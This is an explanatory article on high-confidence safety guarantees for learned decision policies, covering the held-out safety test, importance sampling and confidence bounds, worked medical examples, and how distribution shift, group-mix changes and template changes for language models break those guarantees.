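# When high-confidence safety guarantees fail: distribution shift and violated assumptions

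## How a held-out safety test produces a guarantee

A high-confidence safety guarantee is a mathematical statement that, with at least a chosen probability (commonly 95%), a learning algorithm will not return a decision rule that does harm more often than its user has agreed to accept. Such guarantees come mainly from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how to choose actions from experience of their results. They matter most where trying out a bad rule could hurt people, as in setting drug doses or running a robot near workers. The algorithm uses records of past decisions to propose a new rule, then tests the rule on held-out records. It releases the rule only if the test gives enough confidence that harm will stay within the limit. Otherwise it returns no rule, and the old way of deciding stays in place.

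The guarantee is a theorem, so it holds when its premises hold. The proof is short, and going through it in order shows where each premise is needed.

### Policies, logs and costs

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A doctor who prescribes treatment A to about four patients in five and treatment B to the rest follows a policy, even if nobody has written it down. So do an insulin pump's program and a language model, which assigns a probability to every reply it could give to a prompt. The behaviour policy is the one that was in use while the records were collected. The candidate policy is the new one that the algorithm proposes.

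Each record in the log describes one case: the situation, the action and the outcome. A good log also records the propensity, the probability with which the behaviour policy chose that action. The user gives each outcome a harm score. In the simplest scheme the score is 1 if the patient came to harm and 0 otherwise, so a policy's average score is its rate of harm. A policy's risk is the average score expected if it made all the decisions. The user then sets a risk ceiling, the highest risk they will accept. The ceiling can be a fixed number, such as 0.15, or the risk of the behaviour policy, in which case the new policy must do no more harm than the old one.

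A person can define a cost without knowing what causes the harm. *AI Safety*, a public introduction to the method from UMass Amherst, where much of it originated, gives the example of a medical researcher who looks through traces of blood sugar and marks the ones where it fell too low. The researcher doesn't need to know which pump settings caused the falls, but does have to think of the harm beforehand, because a bound on one cost gives no information about any other.

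### The algorithm, step by step

In 2019 Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, set out the general form of the guarantee:

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the data, a is the algorithm, and a(D) is the policy it returns when run on D. The function g measures how far a policy exceeds the user's limit. With a single ceiling on risk, g is the policy's risk minus the ceiling, so g ≤ 0 means the policy is safe. The number δ (delta) is the probability of failure the user will allow. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm that satisfies the inequality Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

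The guarantee involves two different probabilities. The ceiling of 0.15 is the highest rate of harm allowed under a safe policy, so up to 15 in 100 patients may come to harm under a policy that counts as safe. The delta of 0.05 limits how often the algorithm returns an unsafe policy. If one drew a great many complete data sets from the same source and ran the algorithm on each, at most about 5% of the runs would return an unsafe policy. This probability is over data sets because D is the only random quantity in the formula, and whether a given policy is safe is a fixed fact about that policy. The share of runs that return an unsafe policy is also different from the share of released policies that are unsafe, which delta does not limit. Delta can't be zero with a finite log because any log may be an unlucky sample, and an algorithm that required certainty would never change anything.

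The algorithm begins by splitting the data in two. An earlier version of the work, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017), used 20% of the data to choose a candidate and kept 80% for the safety test. The split addresses the multiple comparisons problem. If an algorithm applied a test with a 5% error rate to twenty unsafe policies and returned any policy that passed, the chance that at least one unsafe policy got through would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, assuming independent errors. A search over thousands of policies has the same problem in a less visible form, since it tends to choose the policy whose results in the sample are most inflated by chance. Testing one candidate on data that had no influence on its choice removes the problem.

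The algorithm next selects a candidate. Among the policies it predicts will pass the test, it searches for the one that scores best on whatever the user wants to maximise. The prediction is deliberately pessimistic, because a candidate that only just looks safe on the selection data will often fail on fresh data. In their regression example, Thomas and colleagues widened the margin of error by a factor of about 1.4 at this stage. The guarantee holds even if the search works badly. A poor search wastes data by proposing candidates that fail, but the probability of releasing an unsafe one is still at most delta.

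The safety test then uses the held-out data to compute an upper bound on the candidate's risk, a number that the true risk exceeds with probability at most delta. If the bound is at or below the ceiling, the algorithm releases the candidate. Otherwise, it returns "No Solution Found".

By definition, "No Solution Found" counts as safe. This is reasonable when an existing policy can continue, such as a doctor's current prescription. But an algorithm that always returned "No Solution Found" would also satisfy the guarantee, so the guarantee by itself is no evidence that an algorithm is useful. Thomas and colleagues concede that the framework may not fit problems that require a new decision whatever the data show.

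### Estimating the risk of a policy that nobody has used

The test has to bound the risk of the candidate, but the log comes from the behaviour policy. The literature calls this task high-confidence off-policy evaluation: "off-policy" because the data come from a different policy than the one under evaluation. The usual tool is importance sampling, a technique from the Monte Carlo simulation work of the 1950s. It reweights each logged case by how much more, or less, often the candidate would have taken the same action:

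importance weight = candidate's probability of the logged action ÷ propensity

The algorithm multiplies each cost by its weight and averages the results. If the candidate would take an action three times as often as the behaviour policy did, each logged instance of that action counts three times.

This average is right in expectation, and one line of algebra shows why. Write β(k|x) for the probability with which the behaviour policy takes action k in situation x, π(k|x) for the candidate's probability, and c(k, x) for the average cost of that action in that situation. For cases in situation x, the expected weighted cost is

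Σₖ β(k|x) × [π(k|x) ÷ β(k|x)] × c(k, x) = Σₖ π(k|x) × c(k, x)

The β outside the bracket is how often the action actually occurred in the log, while the β inside is the recorded probability of that action. The two cancel, leaving the expected cost in situation x under the candidate. Averaging over situations gives the candidate's risk.

The cancellation works only if β is above zero wherever π is. Ozisik and Thomas, in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), state this as the standard assumption that if the behaviour policy never takes an action in some state, neither does the candidate. Under this assumption the estimate is unbiased, but it can be imprecise because a few cases with large weights can dominate the average.

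Precision suffers most when a single case involves several decisions in a row, as in a course of treatment. The weight for the whole sequence is then the product of the weights at each step. With ten decisions, each with a weight of up to 3, the product can reach 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), who propose a new method in *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, call this the "Curse of Horizon" and note that it often makes the bounds from earlier methods too conservative.

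### From an estimate to a bound

An unbiased estimate can still come out too low by chance, so the test adds a margin. Hoeffding's inequality, a result of 1963, supplies one that is valid for any finite number of cases. Take n independent quantities that share the same mean μ and all lie between 0 and b. The probability that their average falls short of μ by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²/b²). Setting this equal to delta and solving for t gives the one-sided bound: with probability at least 1 − δ,

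μ ≤ average + b × √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n)

In the safety test, the quantities are the weighted costs, μ is the candidate's risk, and b is the largest value that a weighted cost can take. The inequality makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution between 0 and b, which makes it attractive but also makes its margins wide. The margin shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many cases. It grows in proportion to b, and so to the largest weight. A candidate that departs sharply from past practice has larger weights and therefore needs more data to achieve the same margin.

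Suppose the candidate is unsafe, meaning that its risk is above the ceiling. The test releases it only if the upper bound is at or below the ceiling, and therefore below the true risk. By Hoeffding's inequality, this happens with probability at most delta. Releasing a safe candidate or returning no solution does not violate the safety requirement. The algorithm therefore violates the requirement with probability at most delta, whichever candidate the selection step produced.

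### A worked example

A doctor treats a condition with treatment A or treatment B, choosing A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2 for every patient. The held-out part of the log contains 2,000 cases. (With a 20/80 split, another 500 would have gone into choosing the candidate.) The candidate policy reverses the doctor's preference: it gives A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6. A patient who got A therefore has weight 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5, and a patient who got B has weight 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3. The cost is 1 for harm and 0 for no harm, so no weighted cost can exceed 3. The user sets the ceiling at 0.15 and delta at 0.05. The margin is then

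3 × √(ln 20 ÷ 4,000) = 0.082

and the candidate passes if its weighted average cost is no higher than 0.15 − 0.082 = 0.068.

Suppose A harms 2% of patients and B harms 3%. About 1,600 of the logged patients got A and 400 got B, so the expected number harmed is 32 for A and 12 for B. The weighted average is (32 × 0.5 + 12 × 3) ÷ 2,000 = 0.026, which matches the candidate's true risk, 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.03. Adding the margin gives a bound of 0.108, so the algorithm releases the candidate. If B instead harms 30% of patients, the expected number of harmed B patients rises to 120, the weighted average to 0.188 and the bound to 0.270, so the algorithm does not release the candidate.

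| | B harms 3% | B harms 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmed patients expected in the log, A and B | 32 and 12 | 32 and 120 |
| Risk of the doctor's policy | 0.022 | 0.076 |
| Risk of the candidate | 0.026 | 0.188 |
| Expected upper bound on the candidate | 0.108 | 0.270 |
| Result at a ceiling of 0.15 | Release | No solution |

These figures vary slightly by chance from one log to another, but in both columns the weighted average would have to land more than seven standard errors from its expected value to change the result. The second column also shows why the weights are needed. The doctor's own risk is 0.076, about half the ceiling, so the overall rate of harm in the log would not look alarming. The danger comes from a treatment that the doctor seldom gives but the candidate would give most of the time.

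The test is much more likely to reject a safe policy than to accept an unsafe one. If B harmed 10% of patients, the candidate's risk would be 0.068, less than half the ceiling, but the algorithm would still reject it about half the time. This is partly because the candidate differs from the doctor's policy, which widens the margin. If the doctor's own policy were tested on the same 2,000 cases, every weight would be 1 and the margin would be only 0.027.

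### The insulin demonstration

Thomas and colleagues introduced the general framework with its best-known application, setting insulin doses for people with type 1 diabetes. (Some of them had already built such algorithms for choosing online advertisements, where the only constraint was that performance should not fall.) Patients inject insulin before a meal, using a dose set by a short formula. It divides the size of the meal by one personal parameter, divides the gap between current and target blood sugar by another, and adds the results. Doctors make an educated guess at the parameters and adjust them at follow-up visits. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, while too much can cause hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar. Severe episodes of hypoglycaemia can triple a patient's five-year mortality.

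The experiment used one virtual patient in a metabolic simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved as a substitute for animal trials in pre-clinical testing. In the set-up Thomas and colleagues describe in the 2017 version, the doctor specifies a range for each parameter, and on each simulated day the pump draws a pair of values uniformly from those ranges. The ranges contained some nearly ideal settings and some dangerous ones. The learning algorithm could narrow them to any of 27 smaller rectangles, each a quarter of the size. It was constrained not to make hypoglycaemia more prevalent than under the doctor's ranges, with delta at 0.05.

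With only 27 candidates, the algorithm tested all of them on the whole log instead of splitting the data as in the procedure above. It divided delta by 28, one share for each candidate and one for the doctor's policy, so that all 28 bounds would hold at once with the required probability. The importance weights were also unusually small. A candidate would have drawn a day's settings four times as often as the policy that generated the log if they were inside its rectangle, and never if they were outside. After a correction that the algorithm applies in this situation, the basic estimate reduces to the average over the days whose settings fell inside the rectangle. A rough model of the patient's metabolism removed some of the noise.

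The baseline was the same method without the safety constraint. It always returned a new policy, and with little data that policy often made hypoglycaemia more prevalent, even though the objective already penalised low blood sugar. In 200 trials, the constrained algorithm never returned a policy that increased hypoglycaemia. It could improve on the doctor's ranges with between one and five months of data. The guarantee did cause a delay. The unconstrained method became safe in 95% of trials after roughly 75 days, whereas the constrained one began to return solutions frequently after 100 to 150. The perfect record was partly due to the metabolic model. Without that model, the constrained algorithm sometimes returned a harmful policy, though with a probability well below 0.05.

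This is good evidence that the statistics work with a realistic amount of data. Thomas and colleagues present it as a proof of principle, not as something to use in a clinic. It provides no evidence about the premises, because the simulation made nearly all of them true. The same simulator produced the log and the later evaluation. The experimenters' own code drew the settings, so the propensities were known exactly, no hidden factor could influence the choice, and every candidate lay inside the range of the data.

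Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) later applied the same design to language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. They fine-tuned three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters each to be as helpful as possible, subject to a deliberately pessimistic limit on harmfulness, and then ran a safety test on held-out prompts. The candidate model generates its own replies to these prompts, so the test needs no importance weights or propensities. A second model, trained on human comparisons, scores the replies for harmfulness, so the guarantee covers harm only as that model measures it.

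### Exact and approximate intervals

The insulin experiment and the main version of the language-model method both used Student's t-test instead of Hoeffding's inequality. The t-test's margin is the standard error of the average multiplied by a constant (about 1.65 for a large sample and a delta of 0.05). In the worked example, when B harms 3% of patients, the standard error of the weighted average is about 0.005, so the t-test gives an expected bound of 0.035, compared with 0.108 from Hoeffding's inequality. Hoeffding's inequality would need about 174,000 cases instead of 2,000 to give a margin as narrow. Thomas and colleagues found a similarly large gap in a synthetic regression problem, where the version with Hoeffding's inequality needed around 500,000 data points to return a solution more than half the time and the version with the t-test needed about 1,500.

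The t-test's guarantee is not proven, because the test is exact only if the average follows a normal distribution. The central limit theorem ensures that the distribution gets close to normal as the number of cases grows, but it doesn't establish how close it is at any particular number. The approximation is worst where rare cases carry large weights, which is common in safety problems. In the version of the example where B harms 30% of patients and the candidate is unsafe, each case has a 6% chance of being a patient who got B and came to harm. If the log has only 30 cases, there is a 16% chance (0.94³⁰) that it contains no such patient. The weighted average and its estimated standard error are then both close to zero, so the candidate passes the t-test even though its real failure rate is about three times what the user allowed. A test using Hoeffding's inequality would add a margin of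 0.67 and reject the candidate every time. With 2,000 cases, the log would almost never lack such a patient, and the t-test does well.

The bootstrap is the other common shortcut. It draws many new samples from the log, with replacement, recomputes the estimate on each, and sets the bound from the spread of the results. Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2016), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, describe such bounds as "semi-safe". An exact method keeps the error rate under delta, but a bootstrap's error rate only approximates delta and can be above or below it, because the method assumes that the sample is representative and a finite sample may not be. The bootstrap needs far less data, about a tenth as much in one earlier comparison that Hanna and colleagues cite. The same tradeoff remains ten years later. The new bootstrap of Wang and colleagues produces tighter intervals than its competitors in most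 of their simulations, but its validity is still established only in the limit, as the number of cases goes to infinity.

Changing the estimate can invalidate the proof, just as changing the margin can. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cases, which reduces the effect of large weights and tends to work better in practice. But it makes the estimate biased, and the shared sum makes each case's contribution depend on all the others. Ozisik and Thomas point out that Hoeffding's inequality and many others like it no longer apply, because they require independence.

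Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if it relies on reasonable but false assumptions. Their main example is using the central limit theorem to treat an average as normally distributed. They defend the use of such algorithms because medical research relies on the same approximations, but they ask designers to state the assumptions openly. They also say that a designer may not call a t-test algorithm Seldonian by declaring that it is only for problems where the average is exactly normal, if people will apply it to problems where the average isn't.

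Taken seriously, this rule reaches well beyond the choice of interval. An algorithm that uses Hoeffding's inequality has an exact margin, but it also assumes that the propensities are right and that future patients resemble past ones. If those assumptions are false for the problems that people will apply it to, then by the same standard it is quasi-Seldonian as well, and there is no central limit theorem to say that the error shrinks with more data. "Exact" means exact given the premises. For the test on logged data with Hoeffding's inequality, they are these:

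1. Deployment draws its cases from the same population as the test data: this lets the average over logged situations stand for the average over future ones.
2. Each action in each situation keeps the average cost that it had in the log: this lets c(k, x) carry over from the past to deployment.
3. The logged propensities are the true ones: otherwise the two βs do not cancel.
4. The data cover every action that the candidate may take, in each situation: otherwise terms are missing from the sum over actions.
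5. No unrecorded factor influenced both the action and the outcome: this lets the patients who got a treatment show what it would do to similar patients who did not.
6. Nobody tampers with the data, and neither the test nor the release alters how people behave: this lets the proof treat the records as genuine draws and the risk as a fixed quantity.
7. The cases are independent of one another: Hoeffding's inequality requires it.
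8. Every weighted cost lies between 0 and a known number b: this sets the size of the margin.
9. The choice of candidate made no use of the test data: this lets the proof apply the inequality to a single policy, fixed in advance.

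## Deployment populations and inputs that differ from the test data

The population in deployment often differs from the one in the test data. For example, a hospital might adopt a dosing rule that was tested at another hospital, or a company might open its chatbot to users in another country. Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution that produced the test data and the distribution in deployment.

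### Four kinds of shift

A clinic might use a rule that assigns a full or a reduced dose based on a patient's age and the result of a kidney blood test. A full dose harms people with kidney disease. The blood test is imperfect, so the rule sometimes assigns a full dose to someone who has the disease. The clinic's patients can come to differ from the test data in several ways.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | In the clinic |
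|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common each situation is | What follows from an action in a given situation | More patients have poor test results, but a patient of a given age with a given result is as likely as before to have kidney disease |
| Label-prior shift | How common each condition is | What the inputs look like for each condition | Kidney disease becomes more common, but people with the disease have the same range of ages and test results as before, and so do people without it |
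| Conditional shift, or concept shift | What follows from a given situation | Possibly how common each situation is | The laboratory changes its method, so the same test result now goes with worse kidneys |
| Demographic shift | How large each group is | Everything within each group | More patients are over 75, but the over-75s resemble earlier over-75s and younger patients resemble earlier younger patients |

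These shifts break different premises of the proof. Covariate shift breaks only the premise that deployment cases come from the same population as the test data. Concept shift breaks the premise that the average harm from each action in each situation stays the same. Label-prior shift usually breaks both. For example, suppose that 30% of people with kidney disease get a borderline test result, as do 10% of people without it. If 10% of patients have the disease, a borderline result means a 25% chance of disease. If half of them have it, the same result means a 75% chance, so giving a full dose at that result is about three times as dangerous.

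Demographic shift is the most flexible of these ideas because the user decides what counts as a group. It is the same as label-prior shift if the groups are people with and without kidney disease, and the same as covariate shift if every combination of age and test result is its own group.

### How a change in the mix raises the risk

Suppose the candidate policy harms 2% of patients under 75 and 40% of patients over 75. If w is the share of over-75s, the candidate's risk is

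0.02 × (1 − w) + 0.40 × w = 0.02 + 0.38w

In the test data, 10% of patients are over 75, so the risk is 5.8%. In a deployment where half are over 75, the risk is 21%. With the ceiling at 15%, the candidate becomes unsafe once more than about 34% of patients are over 75. The drug, the rule and the danger to each patient are the same throughout.

The safety test does not detect this. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the 2,000 held-out cases come from a trial of the candidate itself, so that every importance weight is 1. With delta at 0.05, the margin is again 0.027 and the expected upper bound is 0.085, far below the ceiling. The candidate would fail the test only if the observed rate of harm were about twelve standard errors above its expected value, so the algorithm will release it practically every time. In the deployment where half the patients are over 75, the failure rate is therefore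 nearly 100%, although the user asked for at most 5%.

More data from the original population would not help. With ten million cases, the upper bound would settle just above 0.058, but the risk in deployment would still be 0.21. Delta accounts only for the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample from the right population.

### Shifty: a safety test for a changed mix

Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022), some of whom helped develop the Seldonian framework, extended its safety test to this problem in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*. Their algorithms, called Shifty, apply to classifiers with fairness constraints, but the statistics are the same when the constraint is an upper limit on harm. Shifty needs no data from the deployment population. Instead, it assumes that only the proportion of each group changes, in a way the user can describe, and that the joint distribution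 of inputs and outcomes within each group stays the same.

The easier case is the one where the user knows the new proportions exactly. Shifty then multiplies each case's cost by a reweighting factor that depends on the group the case belongs to:

reweighting factor = group's share in deployment ÷ group's share in the population behind the test data

The group's original share cancels, as the propensity does with importance weights, so the expected value of the reweighted cost equals the risk in deployment. If half of the clinic's future patients will be over 75, each older patient in the test data gets a factor of 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5 and each younger one gets 0.5 ÷ 0.9 = 0.56. The 2,000 cases should contain about 80 harmed patients over 75 and 36 under 75. The reweighted average is (80 × 5 + 36 × 0.56) ÷ 2,000 = 0.21, which matches the risk in deployment.

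Users rarely know the new proportions exactly, so Shifty also accepts an interval for each group's share. It finds the mix within those intervals that gives the highest upper bound, and releases the candidate only if that bound is at or below the ceiling. The highest bound is at least as high as the bound for the true mix, which the true risk exceeds with probability at most delta. Searching over many mixes therefore doesn't raise the failure probability above delta, whereas searching over many candidates can.

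Wide intervals are expensive, however. They raise the worst-case estimate, and they also widen the margin, which grows with the largest possible reweighted cost. The figures for the clinic, with 2,000 cases and delta at 0.05, are these:

| Largest share of over-75s the user allows for | Expected estimate | Largest factor | Margin | Expected upper bound | Result at a ceiling of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
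| 10% (no shift) | 0.058 | 1 | 0.027 | 0.085 | Release |
| 15% | 0.077 | 1.5 | 0.041 | 0.118 | Release |
| 20% | 0.096 | 2 | 0.055 | 0.151 | No solution, narrowly |
| 30% | 0.134 | 3 | 0.082 | 0.216 | No solution |
| 50% | 0.210 | 5 | 0.137 | 0.347 | No solution |

The candidate would be safe at a share of 20% or 30%, but 2,000 cases are too few to prove it. To allow for a share of 30%, the test would need about 53,000 cases to bring the expected bound down to the ceiling. If the data came from a different policy, the test would also need importance weights, and the two factors would multiply. For example, a weight of 3 and a factor of 5 would give a largest value of 15 and a correspondingly larger margin.

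A change in the mix of applicants can make a model violate a fairness constraint for the same reason that it can make a model exceed a limit on harm. Suppose a model must admit women at nearly the same rate as men. The rate for women is an average over women of every racial group, so it can change when the racial mix of applicants does, even if the model's decision rule stays the same.

Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on the Adult Census data, a standard set of US census records for predicting who has a high income. They ran 25 trials per setting with delta at 0.05 and measured how often each algorithm returned an unfair model, both on the original population and after the shift. Shifty's models stayed fair after the shift, while those of existing methods did not. Twenty-five trials are enough to detect a method that fails often, but too few to confirm a failure rate as low as 5%. An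 algorithm with a true failure rate of 10% would have a 7% chance of no failures in 25 trials.

*Safe and Practical Machine Learning* (Giguere, 2021), the doctoral dissertation behind the method, provides more of this evidence. Giguere used student records and required fairness between the sexes while the racial mix changed. He repeated the experiment for five definitions of fairness and made the shifts antagonistic rather than mild or typical. Under all five definitions, the standard Seldonian algorithms lost their guarantee after the shift, while the new ones kept theirs. The new algorithms were less accurate and needed more data before they returned a solution. The size of these drawbacks varied with the definition. For example, under demographic parity, which asks for equal rates of favourable predictions, the version with approximate intervals needed about as much data as a standard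 Seldonian algorithm. Giguere and colleagues claim that with enough training data the guarantee doesn't reduce performance, which fits the clinic example, where a large enough sample shrinks even a wide margin.

Shifty's guarantee no longer applies if the true proportions fall outside the user's intervals or if anything changes within a group. Suppose the clinic allows for a 30% share of older patients, collects enough data and releases the candidate. The share in deployment is exactly 30%, but the older patients are frailer than those in the test data, and the drug harms 50% of them instead of 40%. The risk is then 0.164, above the ceiling, even though every interval contained the true proportion. The user also has to choose the right attribute. Intervals for the proportion of each sex don't protect against a change in age, unless each sex keeps the same mix of ages and risks.

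Giguere's dissertation also covers shifts that are harder to describe than a change in group sizes. The user can, for instance, limit how much the relative frequency of any event may change. In his experiments, the algorithms for these shifts also kept their guarantee after the shift, though they were again somewhat less accurate and needed more data. The user doesn't have to choose an attribute, but somebody still has to supply a number, such as this limit, that can't be determined from the test data.

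### Policies trained on one patient and used on others

In the insulin demonstration of Thomas and colleagues, one virtual patient supplied both the data and the later evaluation. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) studied what can happen when the patients differ. They built a simulator of type 1 and type 2 diabetes and compared eight well-known safe reinforcement learning algorithms in it. These algorithms enforce a limit on average cost while the policy trains, but they have no held-out safety test and no delta. The study therefore examines whether safety in training carries over to different patients and does not directly test a high-confidence guarantee.

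Kwon and colleagues trained policies to recommend insulin injections and meals, with a separate policy for each of three age groups under three conditions: type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump and type 2 without one. They trained each policy on a single virtual patient and then used it to treat nine others. The patients differ in traits, such as insulin sensitivity, that aren't among the policy's inputs. This creates concept shift, because the same readings and the same dose lead to different results in different patients.

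The policies were judged by two clinical measures. Time in range is the percentage of time that blood sugar stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The risk index summarises how dangerous the readings are. The training was meant to achieve a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5.

On the training patients, seven of the eight algorithms met both limits, with a time in range of 83% to 89%. On the unseen patients, all seven broke both limits. Their time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points, to between 74% and 78%, and their risk index rose to between 5.7 and 6.6. The eighth algorithm, PCPO, had no good performance to lose, because it kept its own training patients in range only 37% of the time. The seven algorithms use different training methods but failed by similar amounts, which suggests that the cause is the narrow data rather than any one algorithm. However, Kwon and colleagues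 deliberately trained on a single patient to imitate a scarcity of patient data. This is an extreme choice, so the size of the drop is weak evidence of how a policy trained on hundreds of patients would perform.

Reweighting can't fix this failure because a log from one patient contains no data from other patients to give more weight to. Kwon and colleagues add a shield, a program that checks the policy's recommendations while it is in use. The shield takes the policy's most probable insulin doses, pairs each with every possible meal, and forecasts blood sugar for each pair. If a forecast goes too low or too high, the shield makes that recommendation much less probable. The forecasts come from a learned model that holds several patterns of glucose response and mixes them to fit the patient's own recent readings, so the shield can adapt to a new patient without retraining the policy. When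 blood sugar is below 60 mg/dL, the shield stops forecasting, blocks insulin and orders carbohydrates.

| | Change in time in range with the shield, in points | Algorithms within both limits without the shield | Algorithms within both limits with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | −0.2 to +8.1 | 1 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Type 2 with a pump | +2.0 to +14.2 | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Type 2 without a pump | +0.7 to +11.8 | 0 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

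The shield raised the number of combinations whose average results were within both limits from 2 of 24 to 14 of 24. It worked best on policies that were already fairly good, and it did almost nothing for PCPO because it only adjusts the policy's own preferences. For three of the algorithms, it also made blood sugar more variable in type 2 patients without a pump, although time in range improved slightly. A simpler shield with fixed rules often did worse than no shield. It corrected high blood sugar too aggressively and then had to correct the resulting lows with food, so the readings swung back and forth.

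The shield has its own theorem. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − α, the forecast never exceeds the true blood sugar by more than ε over the forecast period. If the shield permits only actions whose forecast stays above 70 + ε mg/dL, then with the same probability any permitted action keeps the true blood sugar at 70 mg/dL or higher. The user must now assume that the forecasts are accurate for new patients, rather than that new patients resemble the training patient. Kwon and colleagues note that an unannounced meal or acute stress could invalidate the forecasts. The theorem also doesn't fully cover the shield used in the experiments, which leaves some probability on the actions it discourages and switches its forecasts off between 60 and 80 mg/dL, where they had caused needless corrections.

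### New prompts and new templates for language models

For a language model, the population is the prompts that users send. Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee for fine-tuned language models assumes the same distribution of prompts in training and deployment. They expect this assumption to fail in practice, because harmful requests that were rare in the training data may become common and people may reword their requests to evade detection. To check the theorem, they ran the algorithm 30 times with delta at 0.1, and it never returned an unsafe model. But they judged safety on held-out data, so the experiment did not test the effect of a new mix of prompts.

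Other researchers have measured the effect of such changes using a related technique, conformal risk control. A conformal method sets a threshold from calibration data, with a guarantee that holds if past and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Here the threshold applies to each answer's uncertainty score and determines whether a language model answers or abstains. The method picks the most permissive threshold that keeps an upper bound on the error rate, among the calibration questions the model would answer, at or below a ceiling. It closely resembles the safety test, which also uses a held-out sample, an upper bound, a ceiling and a delta.

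Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tried this on three small open models using 1,172 multiple-choice science questions. They set the ceiling at a 10% error rate and delta at 5%, and repeated each experiment 500 times with different random splits of the questions. Even without any shift, the error rate exceeded the ceiling in 9% to 11% of trials, about twice the 5% that delta allows. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration sample, but the bound they use is valid for a sample of any size when the threshold is fixed in advance. The excess probably arises because the method picks the best of 100 thresholds using the same data it tests them on, and because each trial measures the error rate on a finite set of test questions, which adds noise.

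Salem and colleagues then changed the mix of questions. The calibration data contained equal parts easy, medium and hard questions, while the test data was half hard and 17% easy. The error rate exceeded the ceiling in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B and 32% for Llama-3.1-8B. They had sorted the questions by the model's own uncertainty score, which might have produced the failure artificially. When they used a different model's score instead, the failure rates were still between 31% and 39% for all three models.

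A separate threshold for each level of difficulty reduced the failures to zero for Qwen and Llama. If the error rate is below the ceiling within every group, it is below the ceiling for any mix of the groups, so the user doesn't need Shifty's intervals. But this requirement is much stricter. In the clinic example it would rule out the candidate because 40% of the over-75s come to harm, regardless of how small that group is. It also reduced how many questions the language models answered. Salem and colleagues' full method requires the bounds for all the groups to hold simultaneously with probability 95%. Under this method, Qwen's error rate never exceeded the ceiling in 500 trials without shift, but the model answered only 48% of the questions, compared with 85% under a single threshold.

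The company that runs the model can also cause a shift by changing the prompt template, which is the fixed wording that a developer puts around each user's question. Salem and colleagues set Qwen's threshold with a default template, then changed the template while keeping the threshold, the questions and the model the same.

| Template | Error rate with the old threshold | Share answered | Error rate after recalibration | Share answered |
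|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 7.3% | 87% | 7.3% | 87% |
| Formal wording | 7.8% | 90% | 7.8% | 90% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 20.3% | 67% | 6.7% | 36% |

A formal tone made almost no difference, but a request to reason step by step raised the error rate to twice the ceiling. Salem and colleagues explain that the reasoning template makes the model less certain of its answers, but greater uncertainty alone would only make the model abstain more often. It did abstain more, but the answers it still gave were wrong almost three times as often, so the score must also have become worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. This is concept shift, and comparing the new questions with the old ones would not have revealed it.

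Setting a new threshold with examples from the reasoning template brought the error rate back under the ceiling. Salem and colleagues say this takes a few hundred labelled examples. With a 10% ceiling and delta at 5%, the model must answer at least 29 calibration questions without a mistake before any threshold can pass, because a model with a true error rate of 10% would get 28 in a row right more than 5% of the time. In their experiments on moving between sets of questions, 25 examples from the new set were never enough, and 50 were enough for some answers.

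Those experiments also show that a shift can make a system too cautious. Llama could answer 70% of the science questions with a threshold set on those questions, but only 29% with one that Salem and colleagues had set on a much harder exam. Qwen and Gemma, the third model, answered none.

### Thresholds that adapt during deployment

Recalibration requires someone to notice the change and collect new labels. An adaptive threshold instead adjusts automatically, using feedback after each case to make the system slightly more cautious if it made an error and slightly less cautious if it did not. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, compared fixed and adaptive thresholds under three kinds of change, on tasks such as answering factual questions and extracting names from text.

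| Change between calibration and deployment | Fixed threshold broke the ceiling | Adaptive threshold broke the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Later material from the same collection | 15 of 25 runs | 1 of 25 runs |
| Up to three times as many high-risk cases | Up to 56% of runs | Under 12% of runs |
| A different data set | 14 of 16 runs | 14 of 16 runs |

Adaptation worked well for gradual change, but when Kotte calibrated on one data set and deployed on another, it did not help at any of the seven adjustment speeds he tried.

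Part of the explanation is that the models were simply too inaccurate on the new data. Their error rates there lay between 40% and 84%, with a ceiling of 10%. Kotte derives the least that any system must abstain in such a case. Let μ be the error rate if the model answered everything, α the ceiling and p the share of cases it answers. The answered cases contribute at most αp to the overall error rate, and the others at most 1 − p, so μ ≤ αp + (1 − p). Rearranging gives

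share abstained ≥ (μ − α) ÷ (1 − α)

With a 10% ceiling on errors among the cases it answers, a model that errs 40% of the time must abstain on at least a third of cases, and one that errs 84% of the time must abstain on at least 82%. These figures assume an uncertainty score that ranks every wrong answer as less certain than every right one. Real scores rank answers much less accurately, so real systems have to abstain more. Anyone who can label a sample from the new population can compute this minimum abstention rate before deployment and learn whether the ceiling is attainable.

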